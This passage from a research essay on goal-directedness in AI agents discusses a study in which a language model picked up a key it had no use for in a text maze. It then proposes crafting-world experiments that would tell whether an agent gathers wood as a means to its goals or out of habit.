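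These findings suggest that if two goals in ten need no wood and the detour is long, ordinary training should probably teach a capable agent to skip the trees. If one goal in a hundred needs no wood, or the detour takes only a few steps, the agent could keep gathering surplus wood because doing so barely affects its average reward.

### A useless key and a language model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to find its way to a goal square on a map written as text. In one version, it had to collect a key and open a door on the way, and it succeeded every time. In another, they left the key but removed the door, so the key was no longer a means to the goal.

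The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Of its moves that were not on a shortest route, 75 per cent led toward the key. It made few such moves, however, and reached the goal in almost 99 per cent of runs. Some of the pickups may have been accidental, since the model takes the key by entering its square.

In a third version, two routes were equally short, and one contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs, more than the half one might expect if it had no preference. The key again had only a modest influence, because taking it did not make the route longer.

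Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games because of its training data. If so, the model resembles VPT, which chops trees because the players in its training data did. Their instructions also explained what keys were for, which may have made the key seem relevant. The experiment shows that an agent can pursue a familiar means it has no use for, but this tendency need not come from using one skill for many goals.

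### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Three changes to a crafting world would help show whether an agent gathers wood only as a means. The table gives the predictions for a goal-conditioned agent that normally fetches its own wood.

| Change | Gathers only as a means | Gathers out of habit | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply all the wood at the start | Begins crafting at once | Visits the trees first | VPT usually crafted with the logs it had, but it has only one final goal |
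| Remove wood from the recipes | Stops gathering once it has learned the new recipes | Continues to gather | Arghal and colleagues removed the door from a task with a key, but there was no crafting |
| Train on goals that rarely need wood | Gathers only for those goals | Gathers less under every goal | Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied how often keys were in surplus, but their agents had one goal |

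No one seems to have published results from any of these tests that count the unnecessary wood gathered by a crafting agent with many goals. Each test would also need careful design.

Removing wood from the recipes is the hardest change to interpret. An agent that has always needed wood for a pickaxe will go to the trees on its first attempt because it cannot know that the rules have changed. That would be a mistaken belief rather than a habit. To tell the two apart, the experimenter would have to let the agent practise, and compare how long it keeps gathering wood with how quickly it learns other rule changes, such as a new recipe for a torch.

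Supplying the wood avoids this problem because the agent can see what it is carrying. But if the agent has always started with nothing, a full inventory is as new to it as surplus keys were to Langosco and colleagues' agent. The agent in "Simon Says" would be a better subject, since it often began a request with items left over from earlier ones. The experimenter would have to tell it, or train it to expect, that no further requests will follow, so that it has no reason to save wood for later.

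Changing the mix of goals takes the most compute of these tests because each mix requires training a new agent, though a fast world such as Craftax-Classic would reduce the compute needed. The experimenter could also vary the distance to the trees during training. If a shared default causes the surplus, agents should make short unnecessary trips but not long ones, and they should accept longer trips when more of their goals require wood.
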